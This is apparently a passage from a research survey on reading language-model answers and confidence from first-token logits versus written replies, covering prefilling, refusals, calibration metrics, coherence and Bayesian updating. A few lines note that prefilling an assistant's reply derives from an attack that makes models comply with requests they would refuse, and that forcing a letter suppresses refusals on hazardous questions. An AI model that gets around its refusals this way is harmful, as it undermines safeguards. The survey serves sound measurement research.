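The first-token reading uses only the $p_t$ of the candidates. Suppose the first token is "A" with probability 0.30, "C" with probability 0.20 and "The" with probability 0.50. Every reply that starts with "C" gives C as its answer. Two thirds of the replies that start with "A" use it as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C", and also give C. Of the replies that start with "The", 80% give C and the rest give A. The model then answers C 80% of the time, although the logit of "A" is 0.41 higher than that of "C".

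*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) calls the two errors in this example misalignment and misinterpretation. In misalignment, the most probable token isn't one of the candidates. For Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B, it was always "The", as in "The correct answer is". In misinterpretation, the most probable token is a valid letter but isn't used in the sentence to name an answer.

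A low candidate mass indicates misalignment, but it doesn't help detect misinterpretation, because the "A" in "A possible answer" counts towards the mass like any other "A". A researcher can tell the two uses apart by checking the next token. A chosen label is usually followed by punctuation or the end of the answer, while an article is followed by the rest of a noun phrase. Labels that aren't English words, such as "B" and "C", avoid this ambiguity.

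Refusals also cause mismatches, because they tend to open with tokens that a comparison of "A" with "B" leaves out. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B replied to questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards, most of its refusals opened with "I" (as in "I cannot"), while almost none of its other answers did.

The model may also be answering a different question. In an experiment from *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the prompt contains a short note about a passage and quotes a multiple-choice question that ends with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The model then has to estimate how many of 100 readers who saw only the note would get the question right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one case Qwen3 4B gave "A" a probability of almost exactly 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about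 $5 \times 10^{-12}$. When left to write freely, the model answered the quoted question first, putting "A" on one line and "50" on the next.

Renormalising over the five numbers would still produce a normal-looking forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts predicted which questions a reader would get right no better than chance (AUROC 0.49). When the researchers deleted the quoted instruction, none of the three models started with a letter any more. It is worth checking for the same error when asking a model whether a quoted prompt is a test, because the quoted prompt usually contains a request of its own.

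### The 2024 test

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured the mismatch in six instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. They used MMLU and 414 survey questions from OpinionQA that ask for views on public issues. They gave each model every question ten times, with the options in different orders, and generated the replies by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

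The instructions came in four versions. The loosest told the model to select one of the options, a stricter one told it to give only a single letter, and the strictest told it to start its answer with a letter. The fourth contained a dummy question with the options "Option 1", "Option 2" and "Option 3", followed by "Answer: C".

Comparing the first token with the written answer also requires identifying which option a free-text reply chooses. Simple string matching did this correctly for only 55% of the hand-labelled OpinionQA replies. A copy of Mistral 7B trained on labelled replies got 99% right.

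On OpinionQA, the first token and the written answer disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% of the time for Llama 2 70B. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, since the 7B model refused to answer about half the questions, but many mismatches involved no refusal. Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch in every model except the newer Mistral 7B.

The dummy example worsened the match between the first token and the written answer for five of the six models. With it, the first-token reading for Llama 2 70B was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction. The options appeared in ten different orders, so an opinion about their content can't explain this strong a preference for "C". The written answers were spread more evenly. When the researchers changed the example to "Answer: A/B/C", both the first-token readings and the written answers shifted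 towards A and B.

The table shows the results on MMLU, where the instruction asked for a single letter. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
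| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

The first token and the written answer can be about equally accurate even when they often differ. For the older Mistral 7B, they differed on 15.1% of the questions, but their accuracies were within a percentage point of each other, because the number of questions that only the first token got right was close to the number that only the written answer got right. For someone studying beliefs, the mismatch rate matters more because it measures how often the logits would misrepresent the model's written answer to a particular prompt.

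Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written answers scored nothing there. They were still more accurate overall.

### Which reading is more stable

A follow-up, *Look at the Text*, tested how much each reading changes when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Wang and colleagues introduced typos, swapped words and reordered the options on MMLU, then measured the entropy of the answers. An entropy of 0 means the answer never changed, and higher values mean it varied more. The last two columns give the entropy when the options were reordered.

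| Model | Mismatch | First token | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Written answers were clearly more stable in the three models with a high mismatch. In the two models with a mismatch above 50%, they were also less biased toward particular letters than the first-token readings, even after the researchers applied Zheng and colleagues' correction for label preferences. Much of the instability that earlier studies attributed to the models may therefore have come from reading the wrong token. Mistral 7B usually started its answer with the letter, so its two readings were about equally stable.

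Written answers were also more consistent in most models in the earlier test, but its OpinionQA results are harder to interpret because a model that refuses a question in all ten orders is perfectly consistent without expressing any preference between the options.

Measurements of written answers also contain some error. The follow-up reports a written accuracy of 43.1% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 41.0% in the earlier paper, although the first-token figure is the same in both. The difference may come from how the researchers extracted answers from the replies.

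### Starting the reply for the model

Researchers can also prefill the reply by writing an opening such as "Answer:" into the assistant's turn. This is meant to fix the mismatch while keeping the speed of a single reading.

Cappelletti and colleagues tested this on eight instruction-tuned models and 14 sets of questions. Their usual opening was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The table shows how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was a valid letter on MMLU and Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations.

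| Model | MMLU, plain | MMLU, prefilled | Social IQa, plain | Social IQa, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 69.6% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 95.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 35.7% | 93.3% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 56.5% | 53.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 37.1% | 55.3% | 94.3% | 71.5% |

Prefilling worked almost perfectly for Llama and Gemma, but Phi-4 still started with something other than an answer letter on most MMLU questions, and prefilling made two models worse on Social IQa. The token after the letter also became much more predictable in the models examined, which suggests that the letter was less often used as an ordinary word.

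Prefilling raised average accuracy in all eight models, by 1.8 to 25.9 points, when the researchers compared only the valid letters. Gemma 2 9B gained the most, rising from 33.9% to 72.1% on MMLU. Most of that gain didn't require prefilling, since adding "Please answer only with" and the list of options to the prompt raised accuracy to 70.2%. In other models, that instruction often lowered accuracy. Prefilling also lowered accuracy in some cases, such as Gemma 7B's drop from 77.5% to 64.3% on Moral Stories, a test of moral choices.

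The prefilled readings were often about as accurate as freely written answers, but on mathematics and harder science questions the written answers were sometimes more accurate, probably because writing let the model reason. As the Mistral figures show, the two methods can have similar accuracy and still choose different options on some questions. Showing that prefilling recovers the model's own answer would take a question-by-question comparison.

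Prefilling replaces the sum over all openings with the probability of the answer $a$ after one opening that the researcher chose. If the opening doesn't affect the answer, the two are equal and prefilling corrects the first-token measurement. This is plausible for a question like "What is the capital of Australia?", where "The answer is" and "Sure!" should both lead to Canberra.

Prefilling can hide refusals, because the opening "my answer is" commits the model to answering. Cappelletti and colleagues adapted the technique from an attack that gets models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. If a model refuses 90% of the time without the prefill, the prefilled reading shows what it would answer if it had already agreed to, which it would rarely do on its own.

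The wording of the prefilled opening can also affect the results, particularly on moral questions. Across ten openings, the standard deviation of accuracy was below 1 percentage point for every model on MMLU, but ranged from about 3 to 9 points on Moral Stories. A researcher who prefills answers to questions about a model's beliefs or values should therefore try several openings, as well as several wordings of the question.

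Prefilling didn't give stable readings in a large test on political surveys. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) told ten open-weight models to predict particular people's survey answers from descriptions of those people. They presented the options as letters or full text, in the original or reversed order, and measured agreement between the answers with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 with plain first-token probabilities and 0.32 when the response was prefilled with "My answer is". It was 0.74 when the model had to write one of the valid options in a fixed format. Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities to simulate surveys. However, they judged accuracy against real people's answers, so the study doesn't show which method best captures a model's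 own view.

### How much of the mismatch remains

For ordinary multiple-choice questions, newer models can show no mismatch. Guo and colleagues had three Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, answer reading questions about 240 passages. Whenever the researchers could extract a letter from the written reply, it was the letter with the highest first-token score.

Numerical ratings gave more mixed results. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to rate general statements such as "Ducks lay eggs" on several scales. The written rating was the most probable one for 58% to 99% of the statements, depending on the model and the scale. Misalignment didn't explain the mismatches, because valid ratings held nearly all the probability. Qwen3 8B never fell below 95%, while OLMo 3 7B had the lowest figure when rating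 statements from 0 to 100.

Abassy and colleagues treat these disagreements as an upper bound. A number can take several tokens, so a greedy reply may start with a token that doesn't begin the most probable number. For some models, the prompts for the two readings also split into slightly different tokens. Most disagreements were probably small, since written ratings correlated at 0.77 or more with the average rating computed from the probabilities.

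Much larger gaps can still appear when the set-up is wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that scores from written answers and scores from log-likelihoods differed by 1.6 points for Mistral 7B, 12.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 56 for a Qwen model. It attributes the largest gap to a chat template that didn't fit the position where the researchers read the logits. Three set-ups that did fit differed by only 2 points.

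A newer model's first token may also be highly predictable yet carry no information about its answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on school maths problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995. Forcing it to start with a less likely token hardly changed how often it got the answer right, so the 0.995 reflects a habit of phrasing rather than confidence in an answer.

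These results suggest that a mismatch of 50% or more comes from particular models and prompts and is not a general property of instruction-tuned models. All of the results come from open-weight models, mostly small ones, so they may not apply to the largest closed models. Researchers still read answers from first tokens. *UQMIA* (2026) took the answers of twenty instruction-tuned models from the logits of four letters at the start of the reply. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scored open models by log-likelihood and closed models by their written answers, so part of any difference between the two groups could come from the scoring method.

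### When the readings disagree

Researchers who test knowledge disagree about which reading to prefer. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, scores written answers, partly because several commercial models don't provide log-probabilities. It acknowledges that this mixes knowledge with the ability to follow instructions, but treats that ability as a minimum requirement for a modern model. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) scores labels instead, to separate reasoning from the ability to follow a format.

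The choice between the first token and the written answer should depend on the claim being made. Someone who wants to know what users will be told should use the written answer, count a refusal as a refusal, and judge the reply by the position it ends on. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions to classify replies by "where the response lands and not where it starts", with separate categories for balanced and unclear replies.

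The logits can be a better source than the written answer for finding out whether a model has some information. In the experiment with 100 readers, Guo and colleagues also started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". The median candidate mass then exceeded one half in all nine models tested, and the average AUROC of the three Qwen3 models rose from 0.49 to 0.62. The numbers the models wrote unaided were less informative. Qwen3 14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages. The probabilities can preserve small differences between passages that a written number hides. The prefilled forecasts were still poor, with a slightly larger squared error than a constant forecast of 50%.

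Tokens that a model would almost never write can still be informative. In another of their tests, models judged whether their own answers to trivia questions were correct, and the prompt labelled the verdicts "(A) True" and "(B) False". The Qwen3 models nearly always started with a label, so "True" and "False" typically had a combined probability below one in ten million. The relative probability of those two words still separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.86, about as well as comparing the labels after a prefilled opening (0.87). In the forecasts, the candidate answers had a similarly tiny total probability but were useless without prefilling, so only a check against known answers could tell the two cases apart.

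Refusals are the hardest case because the logits may reveal a preference that the written reply withholds, or suggest one that the model doesn't have. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models with assigned personas to judge whether texts were offensive. When the prompt didn't insist on an answer, Llama 3 8B refused 54.6% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 39.7%. Models generally refused less when it did. Ahnert and colleagues cite earlier work by Röttger and colleagues, who found that telling a model to take a clear stance changes which option it picks. Insisting on an answer can therefore change the model's choice instead of revealing one it had withheld.

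Swapping the options gives a partial test. Suppose a model refuses to say which of two politicians, X and Y, it prefers. After a prefilled opening, the logits favour "A" over "B" by 1.5 when X is option A, and by 1.3 when Y is option A. Half the difference between the readings, 0.1, is the preference for X, and nearly all the rest is a preference for the letter or the position. Forcing an answer made the model appear to prefer X much more than it does. If the second reading had been −1.3, the logits would have favoured X under either letter, and the preference for X would have been 1.4.

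A preference that stays the same across such swaps and several prefilled openings is evidence of how the model would choose if it had to. It doesn't show that the refusal concealed an opinion, since the model might favour X only because X's name is more common in its training data.

Some prompts hide a model's preference for not choosing. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) asks models which of two states of the world they prefer and tells them to respond with only "A" or "B". *Think Again!* (2025) instead tells models to select a designated refusal option if they don't want to answer. Wang and colleagues likewise included the "Refused" option when they compared first-token probabilities on OpinionQA. Such an option doesn't capture refusals that begin with "I cannot", so a researcher also needs to measure the probability of those openings before any prefilling. The researcher can then report both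 a strong preference between "A" and "B" and, for example, a 90% chance of refusing.

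## Whether the numbers behave like confidence

A logit comparison can pick the same answer as the written reply on every question and still be wrong about how sure the model is. With two candidates, a logit difference of 2.2 converts to a probability of 0.90. To count as 90% confidence, that number should pass tests of calibration and coherence. Calibration requires that about 90% of the answers assigned a probability of 0.90 are correct. Coherence, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief, requires a model's probabilities to be consistent with one another.

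### Measuring calibration

A researcher needs two things for each answer: a confidence score and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. With two candidates, the score is usually the renormalised probability of the favoured one, which can't be below 0.5. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_m$:

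$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and its confidence scores take only three values.

| Confidence | Answers | Fraction correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.96 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The ECE is $0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.105$. Most of it comes from the bottom row, where the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.16.

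This model got 73 of 100 answers right. If it had reported 0.73 every time, its ECE would be 0, but its confidence would not help identify the wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note this weakness and also that ECE depends on the choice of bins. They contrast ECE with the Brier score, the average of $(\hat p - y)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the confidence and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Always reporting 0.73 gives a Brier score of 0.197. Reporting 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 for the three groups also gives an ECE of 0, but its Brier score is lower, and so better, at 0.191.

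AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.60 for the model in the table, and correcting the confidences to 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 doesn't change it, because the answers stay in the same order.

Researchers can often correct the scale by dividing every logit difference by a constant $T$, which they fit on questions with known answers. With $T = 2$, a difference of 4.6 becomes 2.3, and the confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.91. Dividing by $T$ never changes the order of the scores on two-option questions, so a high ECE may mean only that the scale is wrong. An AUROC near 0.5 means the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For a model's beliefs about its own prompt, the researcher has to fit $T$ on other questions and hope that the same value works.

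### Asking the model to mark its own answer

An answer's probability can be low only because several answers are right. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence*, asked Llama 2 to name an American president, and no name got a probability above 0.377. When they asked about the ultimate fate of the universe, which physicists haven't settled, the top answer got 0.828.

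Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced P(True) to avoid this problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model first proposes an answer. A second prompt then gives it the question and that answer and asks whether the answer is true, and the probability of "True" serves as the confidence. A model could give "Obama" a probability of 0.377 as one name among many and still give "True" a probability close to 1.

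Ma and colleagues propose using the size of the logits as well as their differences. A question might appear three times in a model's training data, each time with a different answer, or 3,000 times with the same three answers. The model's probabilities could be the same in both cases, although it has far more evidence in the second. They treat the $K$ largest logits as amounts of evidence $\alpha_k$ and measure the model's lack of knowledge by $K / \sum_k (\alpha_k + 1)$. With $K = 2$, logits of 20 and 18 give 0.050 and logits of 30 and 28 give 0.033, but the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 in both cases.

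This proposal's weakness is that the training penalty depends only on the probabilities, which don't change when 10 is added to every logit. Ma and colleagues split the penalty into parts and argue that some of them discourage such shifts, but the effects cancel when the parts are added back together into the ordinary penalty. Logit size might still track experience in practice, and they report that their measure is useful, but a researcher would have to check this for each model.

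In early findings summarised by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, base models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and training on human ratings made calibration worse, even when accuracy improved. They cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which documented the effect of human ratings. As explained earlier, rewarding correct answers encourages a model to put all its probability on the most likely answer. Kalai and colleagues (2025) add that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for benchmark scores reward confident guessing.

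Figures for a newer model fit this pattern. *Mind the Gap* found an ECE of at most 0.026 on MMLU for Llama 3.1 8B, presumably the base version. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found 0.246 for the instruction-tuned version on TinyMMLU, a small subset of MMLU. The studies also used different prompts and numbers of questions, so post-training may not account for the whole difference.

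There is little public evidence on how well calibrated the largest current models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

P(True) is poorly calibrated in small instruction-tuned models. Yeom and colleagues found average ECEs between 0.27 and 0.37 on three sets of questions, across ten models and six languages. Asking for the answer in the same language as the question or the verification prompt improved AUROC on two of the sets but did not improve calibration on either.

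Yeom and colleagues also found that the way answers are graded can distort the result. On a sample of multiple-choice replies, an automated judge marked 66.0% as correct, while human reviewers accepted 37.9%. A model with an average confidence of 0.70 would look nearly calibrated under the judge's grades but badly overconfident under the reviewers'. They therefore scored these questions by the chosen letter.

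Another problem is that P(True) has a model judge its own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, in a separate study with Manuel Mager, found that instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when the same answer came from the user. The conversation format therefore influenced the confidence score.

### Token probabilities against stated confidence

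A researcher can also ask the model to write down how confident it is, instead of reading token probabilities. Earlier comparisons of the two methods gave conflicting results about which was better. Kim and Kang (2026) show in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that the result of the comparison depends on where the researcher reads the token probabilities.

The researchers gave four sets of questions to five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, the model wrote a guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The researchers then kept both fixed and computed the guess's token probability after different prompts. Their token score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the guess's tokens. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set.

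| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score after the question, with the reply opened by "Answer:" | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score in the prompt that produced the guess | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than the token score after a bare question, but a lower one in the original prompt. The token score's ECE is nearly the same in both contexts, although the score is usually too low after the bare question and too high in the original prompt. After the bare question, the average token score was 0.149, below the accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. In the original prompt it was 0.732, above the accuracy in all 20.

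The instruction caused most of the change in ranking. Just adding a request for a short guess to the question made the token score slightly better than stated confidence by AUROC. This is probably because a chat model tends to answer a plain question with a full sentence, so the probability of a bare "Canberra" partly depends on how the model phrases its answers.

This is less of a problem for comparisons between listed options. When the models answered with a letter, changing the prompt altered the gap in ECE between the two methods by 0.057 or less in four of the five models. In the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, the gap changed by 0.148 on one set of questions and 0.343 on the other. The prompt change never affected which method had the better AUROC.

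Stated confidence has its own defects. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier results in which instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Kim and Kang gave models answers to rate and found that the form of an answer affected stated confidence more than its correctness did. Confidence was only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one, but it rose by 0.114 when the standard form of a correct answer replaced another accepted form.

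*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a method that combines the two approaches. The model starts to write its confidence as a decimal, "0.", and the researchers read the probabilities $P(d)$ of the ten digits that could come next. They then compute

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

If the model is evenly split between 8 and 9, $c$ is 0.90, while the written number would show only one of them. After fine-tuning to improve stated confidence, the AUROC of $c$ rose from 0.836 to 0.877 on questions like those in training, and its Brier score fell from 0.312 to 0.228 on unfamiliar questions.

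### Whether the logit difference reads out the evidence

A well-calibrated score can come from a rule of thumb. A model might favour famous cities when asked which of two cities is larger, and a researcher could fit a scale that turns fame into accurate probabilities. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the logit difference is such a preference score or reflects the evidence the choice depends on.

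Their test comes from a theory in neuroscience called statistical decision confidence. Suppose an image favours answer A over answer B by an amount $\Delta$, which the experimenter controls. The observer has only a noisy internal version of it,

$$d = \Delta + \varepsilon$$

and chooses A if $d$ is positive and B if it is negative. Confidence is the probability that the choice is correct given $d$, and it rises with the size of $d$. If the logit difference rises and falls with $d$, it should show four signatures:

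1. The model chooses A more often as the evidence for A increases.
2. The logit difference between A and B rises with the evidence for A.
3. Among images with equally strong evidence, the model is right more often when the logit difference is larger in either direction.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, the size of the logit difference rises on correct choices and falls on errors.

A rule of thumb that roughly follows the evidence could also produce the first two. The last two are more demanding because they concern variation that the strength of the evidence doesn't explain.

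Confidence on errors should fall as the evidence gets stronger. An error occurs when the noise outweighs the evidence and puts $d$ on the wrong side of zero. When the evidence is strong, noise that large is rare, and noise large enough to push $d$ far past zero is much rarer, so most of the remaining errors leave $d$ close to zero. The table shows this for an observer whose noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

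| Evidence $\Delta$ | Errors | Average size of $d$ when correct | Average size of $d$ when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

The two averages start together and move apart as the evidence gets stronger, a pattern that Kumaran and colleagues call the folded X.

A language model gives identical logits for identical images, so repeating an image produces no variation. The researchers instead made many images with the same $\Delta$ that differed in irrelevant ways. In the contrast task, the model saw two patches of visual noise side by side and chose the one with the higher contrast. Each patch had a new random pattern, and the researchers swapped the letters for left and right in half the trials. In other tasks, the model judged which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was more angular or more round.

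The version of Qwen 2.5 7B that accepts images showed all four signatures in all three tasks. In the contrast task, the strength of the evidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.864. The size of the logit difference did better, at 0.907, and the two together reached 0.926. As the contrast difference grew, the size of the logit difference rose on correct choices (slope 8.08) and fell on errors (slope −1.11). With one scaling constant fitted for each task, the confidence scores were also well calibrated on new images.

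The pattern appeared despite a strong answer bias. In the circle task, Qwen would choose the lower circle only about 12.5% of the time when the two circles were the same size. A logit difference of zero therefore didn't mean equal evidence, even though the difference followed the evidence closely.

Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and the reasoning model Gemini Flash 3 gave similar results, except that in Gemma 3's contrast task the size of the logit difference stayed flat on errors instead of falling. The researchers dropped Gemma 4's circle task because its accuracy was close to chance.

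The results also held for remembered facts. Across 50,000 questions about which of two cities has more people, Qwen was right 61.8% of the time. The size of its logit difference rose with the population ratio on correct answers (slope 0.304) and fell on wrong ones (−0.145). But the size of the difference had an AUROC of only 0.59 for separating correct answers from wrong ones, so a score can vary as confidence should and still be a weak guide to which answers are correct.

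In another experiment, Qwen was prompted to withhold its answer to a contrast question if it estimated that the answer had less than a 60% chance of being correct. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, and the ones it kept were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% for all its answers. In 91.6% of cases, Qwen made the same choice as a rule that withholds the answers with the smallest logit differences.

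However, 91.2% of the withheld answers were correct. If the model had followed the instruction using calibrated confidence, fewer than 60% would have been correct. Its choices therefore reflected which answers it was more confident in much better than they reflected how confident it was. The researchers had picked the 60% threshold because looser instructions made the model keep nearly every answer and stricter ones made it withhold nearly every answer.

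The full pattern disappeared in complex visual reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemini blurred images of coloured objects and asked whether two groups were equal in number or whether a certain object was present. Using the size of the logit difference together with the amount of blur still predicted which answers were correct better than using the amount of blur alone, with an AUROC 0.029 to 0.072 higher. But when the models answered incorrectly, the logit difference stayed flat or rose slightly as the images became clearer.

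The researchers don't treat this as a failure of the theory. Higher contrast on the right is evidence for "right", but a sharper image isn't evidence for either "yes" or "no". Blur measures how much information is available, and nobody knows how it relates to the internal evidence $d$ that the model might use to count objects. Unless that relation is known, the theory doesn't predict a fall in confidence on errors. The model may also have used irrelevant information, ignored relevant information or combined it badly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

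This defence is reasonable, but it limits what the theory can establish about most questions that interest researchers, because nobody has a scale of evidence for whether a statement about history is true, let alone for whether a prompt is a test.

Even in the simple tasks, the signatures don't show that the logit difference is a calibrated probability, because any score that rises with $d$ would produce them. Kumaran and colleagues note that if the evidence became less reliable, a calibrated score would shrink to match, while a score that tracked only raw evidence would stay the same even though the answers were right less often. With the second kind of score, a difference of 2 could mean 88% accuracy on one kind of question and 70% on another. Their experiments didn't vary the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength.

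### What coherence requires

Probability theory restricts how the credences of one agent can fit together. For a proposition $p$, its negation and a second proposition $q$,

$$P(\text{not } p) = 1 - P(p), \qquad P(p \text{ and } q) \le P(p)$$

A model can't coherently give 0.6 to "this message is a test" and 0.7 to "this message is a test written by a safety team".

The usual argument for these rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, known as a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that assigns 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative. The agent should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if the first outcome occurs, and 0.50 for a similar ticket on the second. The two tickets cost 1.10 in total but always return 1.

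The probabilities of a proposition and its negation should add up to 1. A researcher can't test this with the renormalised probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for a single question, because those always add up to 1. The researcher has to ask about the proposition and its negation in separate prompts, then add the two probabilities of "Yes" before applying the earlier correction for answer bias, because that correction forces them to add up to 1.

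Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. Suppose a researcher asks about four messages, two of which are tests, using a separate prompt for each question.

| Message | Probability of "test" | Probability of "real" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a test) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 (a test) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 (real) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 (real) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Half of the claims with a probability of 0.5 are true, all the claims with a probability of 1 are true, and none of the claims with a probability of 0 are. The probabilities are therefore perfectly calibrated, but for every message, the probabilities of a claim and its negation don't sum to 1 as they should.

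A second model might give every message 0.99 for "test" and 0.01 for "real". These numbers are coherent, and no set of bets at the odds they imply is certain to lose. But only half the messages are tests, so the ECE is 0.49.

### Updating on evidence

Coherence also governs how credences should change. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be two hypotheses and $x$ a piece of evidence. In log-odds, Bayes' theorem becomes

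$$\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

The left side is the change in log-odds after the evidence, which for single-token answers is the change in the logit difference. The right side measures how much better the first hypothesis predicts the evidence than the second does.

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured both sides of the theorem using only token probabilities. In one example, a speaker discussing literature says "My favourite author is", and the researchers compared the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" before and after adding the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." In separate runs, they measured how likely that sentence was after the speaker had named each author. They did this for 6,460 combinations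 of hypotheses, evidence and conversation, using base models with up to 14 billion parameters.

The correlation in the table is between the expected and observed changes. The slope is how much the log-odds moved, on average, for each unit of change that Bayes' theorem required, so it should be 1.

| Model | Correlation | Slope | Change in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.14 billion parameters | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% |
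| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.658 | 0.381 | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

Larger models were more coherent, but the log-odds changed too little in all of them. Suppose Shakespeare leads Austen by 1.5 in log-odds, and the new sentence should move them by 2 towards Austen. A coherent model would then favour Austen by 0.5. With a slope of 0.457, the log-odds move by only 0.9, so the model still favours Shakespeare by 0.6.

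A high correlation is therefore not enough, since a model whose probabilities always moved half as far as they should would still have a correlation of 1. Imran and colleagues don't know why the slopes are so low, but they suspect it is partly because the evidence sentences were much less likely than the hypotheses. Measurement error could also contribute, because a sentence's probability depends on its wording as well as its content, and random error in the expected changes flattens the slope.

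They also acknowledge that these probabilities may not reflect beliefs that would guide a model's actions. The test has the model predict what a fictional speaker will say next, so it measures the coherence of text prediction more directly than the coherence of a chatbot's views. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same correlation to models' stated and internal beliefs about an opponent.

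### Beliefs that drift without evidence

A coherent agent can't expect its credence to move in a particular direction. If its credence is 0.6 and it thinks there is an even chance that the next piece of evidence will raise it to 0.8, the alternative must be a fall to 0.4, so that the average remains 0.6. A sequence of credences with this property is a martingale. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests for this property by regressing changes in belief on the earlier belief. The slope should be zero, and a positive slope would mean that high credences tend to rise further and low ones to fall further.

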